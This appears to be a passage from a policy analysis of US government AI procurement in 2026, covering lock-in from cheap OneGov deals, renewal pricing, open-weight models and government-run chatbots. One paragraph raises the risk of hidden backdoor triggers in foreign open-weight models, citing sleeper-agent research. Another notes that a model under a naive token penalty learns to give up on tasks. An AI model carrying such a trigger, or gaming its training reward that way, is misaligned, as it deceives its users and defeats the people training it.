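Labs pay for computing every time someone uses a model, so a dollar from a large agency does not come close to covering the cost. They may accept the loss for publicity, or to keep a rival from winning the agency first. They may also expect to recover the loss later, because switching to another product becomes harder with every month of use. Staff save projects and prompts, offices build the tool into their routines, and managers write training material for it.

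Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, made this argument in a March 2026 paper on the promotional prices. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her view that the "true economics" of such a deal emerge later, as the agency becomes more dependent and loses negotiating power. She thinks habit is a greater danger than technical incompatibility. She told a webinar in August that she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects saved there. She also noted that federal purchasing rules already warn officials about suppliers that price below cost to win a customer.

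The supplier's power at renewal has a limit, though. Suppose a rival charges *p* a year for an equally good service, switching would cost the agency *S*, and the next contract lasts *T* years. The agency does better to stay as long as its present supplier charges less than

*p* + *S* / *T*

per year. For an invented agency that has used ChatGPT for a year for a dollar, assume that:

- 10,000 employees have accounts and 4,000 of them use the service regularly.
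- The normal price is $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year, and a rival charges the same. OpenAI gave $15 as its monthly licence fee in September 2026.
- Each regular user would need eight hours to move saved work and learn the rival's product, and an hour of staff time costs $60. That comes to $1.92 million.
- The agency would have to rebuild 50 shared workflows, at 40 hours each, for another $120,000.

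Switching would cost $2.04 million. If the next contract lasts two years, OpenAI can charge up to $2.82 million a year, or $23.50 per user per month, before the agency would save money by leaving. At that price the agency would pay $5.64 million over three years, including the year that cost a dollar. A three-year contract at the normal price would have cost $5.4 million, so OpenAI would have recovered its whole discount and another $240,000.

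The result depends heavily on the assumption of eight hours per regular user. At seven hours, the two totals are equal. At two hours, switching costs $600,000, and the agency comes out at least $1.2 million ahead because of the cheap year. An agency can therefore protect itself by keeping its prompts and workflows in a form that works with any model, as the federal rules on lock-in recommend.

OpenAI might not charge the maximum either. It may want the agency's goodwill, and a rival may still be giving its own service away.

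### When the offers ran out

By August 2026 the offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to end on 30 September, and GSA had not announced what would replace them. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* had originally advertised the dollar price for Claude until 10 August, before the end date moved. Google's terms required customers to renew at a price per user. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect the next price to be a dollar. He expected suppliers to base it on agencies' actual usage and to show how they had calculated it.

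Usage data can make a price easier to justify, but it also tells a supplier which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

OpenAI settled first, with a new agreement that runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay half price for the tokens they use, with no access fee or minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived the $15 licence fee. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, called usage-based pricing "the next logical step" now that agencies had tried the tools.

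Anthropic first extended its dollar offer to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. On 27 October it replaced the offer with a 40 per cent discount on usage. Google extended its 47-cent price to 15 November, let it lapse and then extended it again, as Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported on 18 November. A week later, GSA's *Buy SI* listed the following prices. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", which GSA now uses in place of "AI".)

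| Supplier | Price in late November 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

Usage-based pricing suits an agency whose staff only ask occasional questions. If each of the 10,000 employees in the example used $4 worth of tokens a month after the discount, the agency would pay $480,000 a year, less than the $1.8 million for licences.

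The bill can rise very quickly once people start running agents, which may use thousands of tokens on a single task. If 500 of those employees became heavy users at $300 a month each, the agency's bill would rise to about $2.3 million a year, and those users, five per cent of the staff, would account for 80 per cent of it. With 1,000 heavy users, the bill would be about $4 million.

FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that analysts at Gartner and Forrester have warned about this problem. Gartner complained that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count tokens. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits. These keep spending within the budget, but the people who have found the most uses for the tool will often reach them first.

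A percentage discount also does not fix the price. GSA described OpenAI's offer as "stable, discounted pricing", but did not mention in its announcement any cap on the list price to which the 50 per cent discount applies.

### The HHS notice

HHS gave the clearest sign of dependence. It had rolled Claude out to its whole workforce in December 2025 and moved to disable it in March. On 19 October, with the dollar price about to expire, the department announced that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition to keep the service running. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls (FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026)).

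ChatGPT and Gemini can do all of these things. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that if switching had become too costly, the department had negotiated badly. HHS also argued more narrowly that it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which by definition no other company could supply. But an agency could use the same argument to avoid competition for any software it already has.

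The notice probably did not help the government's bargaining position. Eight days before GSA announced Anthropic's new price, HHS publicly declared that no other product would meet its needs, although the two sides may already have agreed on the price by then.

HHS described the award as a stopgap until it holds a competition for contracts with several AI suppliers. The department's experience in March also suggests that it could manage without Claude if it had to. It is much less likely to give Claude up by choice, because doing so would disrupt its staff's work and might save little money.

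### The case for the cheap offers

GSA defends the programme mainly on the grounds that it saved money. It puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. The AI savings equal about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees who, by GSA's count, gained access to AI tools.

GSA's announcement does not explain how the agency calculated the saving. If GSA compared the dollar price with the list price for everyone who got an account, it overstated the saving, because few agencies would have bought a full-price licence for every employee. Still, agencies got a year of use for almost nothing, with no obligation to renew. They also learned which staff needed the tools before deciding whether to pay full price, so they could avoid buying licences that would go unused.

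Savings estimates for the new agreements need even more care, because they can imply heavy spending. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the value of the company's discounts to government at $1 billion. If all of that comes from a 40 per cent discount, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion.

The second defence is that millions of public servants have become familiar with AI. The published numbers mostly measure access. GSA had counted more than 120 orders by May 2026. Its figure of 3.5 million people exceeds the federal civilian workforce of just over two million, so it probably includes military staff or counts some people more than once. OpenAI reports more than a million government users, but that includes state and local employees.

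Anthropic comes closer to measuring use. It reports that weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October, and that usage across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. It gives no starting numbers, so the eightfold rise could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. The increase still shows that the ban did not lastingly reduce civilian demand.

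Staff familiarity with AI is the part of the bargain that an agency can keep. Someone who has learned to check a model's sources and give it clear instructions can do the same with another company's model. But if an agency cancels its official service, staff who are used to the tool may start pasting documents into personal accounts, where the agency has no control over the data. In a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

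The third defence is that the government bargains better as one buyer. Stanton argues that agencies that buy separately lose negotiating power and get inconsistent terms. Tillipman replies that the cheap offers have already weakened the government's position. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in her March paper.

The renewals give each of them some support. GSA got large discounts for more than two years without promising to buy anything, so an agency can leave OpenAI or Anthropic whenever it likes. Google and xAI are still charging less than a dollar, which limits what the other two can charge. On the other hand, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state got this discount in June. The federal government, a far larger customer, got 40 per cent off four months later. The two deals may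 cover different products, but the comparison does not suggest that size alone gets the best price.

GSA could probably negotiate for easier switching as well as a lower price. If its agreements required suppliers to export saved projects and prompts in a common format, agencies would need fewer hours to switch suppliers. Suppliers would then have less room to raise prices at renewal, so even agencies that never switched would benefit.

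## What governments can run or build without the labs

An agency that loses one lab's model can usually buy another's. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all stopped supplying the US government, it would have to rely on any copies already on its classified networks that the licences let it keep, and on whatever models it could build or, much more easily, download.

### A copy that nobody can take back

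On 16 October 2026 the American start-up Reflection AI published the 501 billion weights of Beam, its first open model. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Beam is under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. At two bytes per weight, the files take up about a terabyte. An agency could download them, copy them onto a classified network and keep using them even if Reflection went bankrupt or fell out with the Pentagon.

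With Beam, the agency has custody of the model, is not bound by a usage policy, and can retrain the model without asking anyone. The contracts with the big labs leave these points open. In the earlier example of the helicopter maintenance reports, the Pentagon risked ending up with an adapter for a model it was no longer allowed to run. If it used Beam, it could keep both the adapter and the model.

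The tuning would take little computing power. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and Beam uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on a billion tokens of reports would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish in under seven hours at 30 per cent of its peak speed.

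An agency could teach Beam the vocabulary of helicopter repair in a day, but making the model a much better agent would take far more work. Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards good results. It used 10,500 GB300 chips to run more than 100 million attempts. The engineers also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens, which is hard to get right. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that under a naive penalty a model learns to give up on the task, because that uses fewer tokens. Few agencies have staff who have dealt with problems like this one.

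Some open-weight licences are more restrictive. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires a company with more than $20 million in revenue to reach a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model as a service. The Pentagon gets much of its AI through large contractors, so its use of the model might still depend on Meta's consent.

An open-weight release also leaves out much of what a government would need to make the next version. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

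Companies can also stop publishing model weights. Meta became known for open models with Llama, but Epoch AI lists the first Muse Spark model, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's online service. Meta returned to open weights later that year. It cannot recall weights it has already published, but it has no obligation to publish more.

### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and public closed models on 3 December 2026. He took each open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and looked up when a public closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177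 days behind.

These figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day each day, and it will shrink again when someone publishes a better open model.

Others have found somewhat larger gaps. In the spring, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, put one Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* looked at cyber skills in particular, as did Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran 70 narrow tasks.

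| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best at each time | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
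| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The American models matter most to the Pentagon because it is unlikely to put Kimi on a classified network. A Chinese developer could have trained in a hidden trigger like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and even testers with the weights might miss it. So the practical lag for classified work is closer to Ergo's six months than to Kimi's three. Raschka notes that all these comparisons leave out the labs' unreleased models.

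Six months is not long by the standards of military purchasing. When the Pentagon began removing Claude in March 2026, no public model was as good as Ergo by Raschka's measure. Claude Fable 5 was the first to reach Ergo's score, in June. If the Pentagon had to give up all closed models today, it could replace them with something better than the version of Claude it had found so hard to give up.

Relying on open models is riskier in cyber defence. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A government left with only open models would still have a powerful cyber tool, but so would any criminal group with a few thousand dollars, and a rival state with a newer closed model would have a better one.

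After a cut-off, the government's position would depend mainly on whether companies kept publishing weights. If American companies did so at the current pace, the government would stay about six months behind the frontier. If they stopped and the government used Ergo unchanged for two years, it would end up about two and a half years behind, or 35 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of progress. Open models might also improve more slowly if closed ones became harder to reach, because some developers may train on closed models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude on a large scale.

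### What the Nvidia and Reflection agreements add

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements to use AI on classified networks included two suppliers of open-weight models, Nvidia and Reflection. Under Secretary Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). It was new to the department's leadership, but an Army team had been hosting open models since 2024.

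Anyone can download Nvidia's Nemotron models, so the Pentagon did not need an agreement to get the weights. The agreement gave it clearance to run them on secret networks and a supplier to call when something breaks. The Pentagon can also get the models to users through Palantir, which is bringing Nemotron into systems cut off from outside networks, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

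Staff can inspect and modify Nemotron, which TechSpot says is useful for tailoring it to defence work. The right to modify the model is probably more useful than the right to inspect it, because nobody can yet predict much from a model's weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open source improves security, but he has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips that customers need to run a model on their own premises.

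The Reflection agreement was a bet on an unreleased product, since Beam came out more than five months later. Some of the companies were still finalising details when the Pentagon announced the agreements. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much, if anything, it would pay.

Reflection's arrangement with the Department of Energy goes further. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the company will supply models to the department's 17 national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The laboratories can customise the models for their own data, and Reflection can use the department's computers for the programme's projects. Los Alamos installed a closed OpenAI model for its scientists in 2025, so Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, overstated the case when he told Axios, "You can't do scientific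 discovery on a closed model." But a laboratory that wants to retrain a model on secret weapons data has much more freedom with an open one.

### The government's own chatbots

Before GenAI.mil, the Air Force and the Army each ran a chatbot of their own.

| Tool | Who built it | Models underneath | People who have used it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force Research Laboratory, with industry | Commercial tools | More than 700,000 | Shut down on 31 December 2025 |
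| CamoGPT | Army AI Integration Center | Open models from Meta, Google and Mistral | 75,000 by August 2025 | Kept for research |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Ask Sage, a contractor | More than 23 commercial models | – | In use in January 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | The Pentagon, with the labs | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | More than 1.6 million by June 2026 | In use |

CamoGPT is the best example of what a government can do without a contract with a frontier lab. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, describes a team of three service members and five contractors that ran it on both secret and unclassified networks. There was one team member for every 9,400 users, though only thousands of people used the tool on a given day. The team hosted models that companies had published. "Our team does not train LLMs," said Aidan Doyle, an engineer on the team, who wanted an Army-specific model that would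 understand the service's acronyms and doctrine.

The Air Force's tool had more users but was in use for less time. The Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT on its own software platform in Rome, New York, and released it in June 2024. It had 80,000 users within three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from Army networks in April 2025.

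When GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, the Air Force gave NIPRGPT's users three weeks to leave. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and that the Air Force had provided no tool for exporting them. Contractors had assembled much of the system, and it was due to close when "the current contract" ended. Running NIPRGPT inside government therefore did not free the Air Force from suppliers or protect users from losing their work.

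The Army kept CamoGPT but returned it to research and development after giving its staff the commercial workspace, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). That workspace runs on Ask Sage's software, and users buy tokens by subscription, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The workspace makes it easy to change models, but the Army depends on Ask Sage to make the change. The Navy has made GenAI.mil mandatory, DefenseScoop reports, while the Coast Guard is still developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

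The Pentagon's AI office also moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil in June 2026, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. In each of these cases except the Coast Guard's, the Pentagon moved people from a tool it ran itself to one that depends on commercial models. The new tools are probably better. But the government now has less reason to keep people who can host models, because it needs them only if it hosts models itself.

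The AI office, CDAO, says 1.6 million people sent "tens of millions of prompts" on GenAI.mil in its first six months. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user sent between 12 and 56 prompts, or at most about two a week. Some people use it constantly, so many others must have tried it only once or twice.

CDAO also counts hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform, although one of the officials who spoke to Vincent in September had complained that it was impossible to build them there. Both could be right if they mean different things by "agent". CDAO may count a saved set of instructions with a few documents attached. The official seems to have wanted software that could act in other systems, which needs connections that the portal lacked.

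The Pentagon is training sailors to build agents, and that skill will still be useful if the Pentagon switches from Gemini to another company's models. The agents themselves may be harder to move if they rely on Gemini's features.

### What it would take to build one

To train a frontier model, a government would need computing power, money, data and people. The US Energy Department's laboratories own some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, though the leading AI companies have ordered far more chips.

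| Holder | Machine or deal | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Venado | 2,560 |
| Lawrence Livermore | El Capitan | 44,544 |
| Argonne | Aurora | 63,744 |
| Argonne, with Oracle and Nvidia | Solstice, announced in October 2025 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic | Deal with Google, announced in October 2025 | Up to 1,000,000 |

The chips differ in speed, so it helps to estimate how long a training run would take. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. Each of El Capitan's chips can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 30 per cent of its peak speed, El Capitan could complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about two months. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch's equally speculative estimate for Grok 4, would take about 14 months.

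So the government could probably supply the computing power to train a model on the scale of those from 2025. But El Capitan exists to simulate nuclear weapons, and the weapons laboratories would have to give it up for those two months. A lab also needs computing power for experiments before the main run. Reflection's 10,500 newer chips had about 60 per cent of El Capitan's peak speed, and Reflection used them for a single stage of training a model that is less capable than the frontier models.

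Money is a smaller obstacle. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for each GB300 chip, a training run the size of GPT-5's would cost about $100 million. Even if experiments and failed runs made the whole project 20 times as expensive, the total would be about $2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget.

Governments have only some of the data they would need to build a capable model themselves. Agencies hold secret records and scientific results that no lab can buy, and training on these could make a model much better at government work. To give a model general ability, agencies would also need trillions of tokens of public text and code, and they would have to learn how to clean and combine them. The labs keep those methods secret, and Mozilla found that companies that publish their models' weights mostly do too.

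Hiring is the hardest part of working without the labs. The main US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The national laboratories are exempt from many federal pay limits and could pay more than an ordinary agency, but they could not match Meta's offers. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme announced in December 2025, aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. These recruits can help agencies use AI well, but hardly any will have trained a frontier model.

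No US agency appears to have announced a plan to train its own general-purpose frontier model. The Energy Department comes closest. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission called for AI models for particular sciences, and Argonne researchers have trained smaller scientific language models called AuroraGPT. But the department turned to Reflection for the general model underlying its research.

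### France, Britain and Switzerland

In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement covers all the armed forces and several public research bodies, and the ministry's own AI agency manages it. The ministry said the systems would run on French infrastructure, which could mean the agency's classified supercomputer near Paris or a French company's data centre. The statement does not by itself establish that the weights are on state computers.

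The French military can retrain any model that Mistral has released under an open licence. Whether it can change Mistral's closed models depends on contract terms that the ministry has not made public. The US Army put Mistral's published models into CamoGPT without any comparable agreement, so the main benefit of the French deal is access to what Mistral does not publish and help from its engineers. France also has legal authority over Mistral, which it lacks over OpenAI. But neither of the leading open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison is Mistral's, so France may have to accept weaker models in exchange for control.

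Britain relies much more on American labs. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July to look for ways to use their models in public services. The memorandums are not legally binding and do not give Britain the models' weights, so the labs decide how the models change. The Ministry of Defence came closer to holding weights itself in September 2025, when it signed a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud isolated from outside networks. If the ministry runs Gemini there, the weights will be on isolated machines in Britain, but inside a system that Google designed.

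Britain has invested more in understanding models than in owning them. AISI can test closed models before release and compare them with open ones. That expertise would help Britain choose a replacement if a lab withdrew. The government would keep the expertise as long as it kept the staff.

Switzerland is the only one of the three whose public institutions have trained a large model. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. As Mozilla notes, they published the data and training code along with the weights, so anyone may change the model or study how they made it.

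Apertus also shows that having a supercomputer does not guarantee a highly capable model. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi is far more capable. The Swiss team had stricter aims, including respect for copyright and support for more than a thousand languages, and Moonshot had a few more months of published research to draw on. Even so, most of the difference must come from how the two teams used their computing power. A government that bought more chips would not close that gap without better methods and people experienced in using those methods.

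### Whether running and adapting is enough

Companies that favour open weights argue that a customer can own AI without training it from scratch. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Laskin: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." An August 2026 letter published by Microsoft (2026) credits open-source software with giving American engineers a shared foundation on which they built their "institutional sovereignty", and argues that open-weight models could do the same. Nvidia, Palantir, Reflection and Microsoft signed an industry statement, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. These companies sell chips, cloud services or software that customers need to run open models, so they would gain if governments agreed.

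Their argument is still good for office work that does not need the newest model. Eight people could provide CamoGPT to 75,000 users. For such work, a government with Beam or Ergo, a few servers and a small skilled team has a capability that would probably pass the two-year test. The government would also have final control over how the model is used and what it refuses, which the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic to get.

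The comparison with open-source software has a weakness, though. With the source code of the Linux operating system, a government can hire programmers to fix and extend it, but with Ergo's weights, it can adjust the model but not make the large improvements that come from a new training run. If Amazon stops publishing new versions, the government will have the last one and no good way to keep it competitive, which would hurt its cyber defenders first.

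Being able to build models would end this dependence only if the government's models were good enough to use. If an agency spent five years training a model that was two years behind the frontier when finished, staff would prefer an open model from Amazon that was six months behind, and would use the agency's model only in an emergency.

A government could also take a middle course by keeping a team that can train the best open model further. With 200 researchers at $500,000 each and 10,000 chips at $4 an hour each, the team would cost about $450 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. It would only need to make an ageing open model noticeably better at the few tasks where the government must not fall behind, rather than match Anthropic or OpenAI. It could practise on each new release while the labs were still cooperating. The Energy Department has the computers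 for this and could start with Reflection's models, but the government would still have to recruit 200 people with the right experience.
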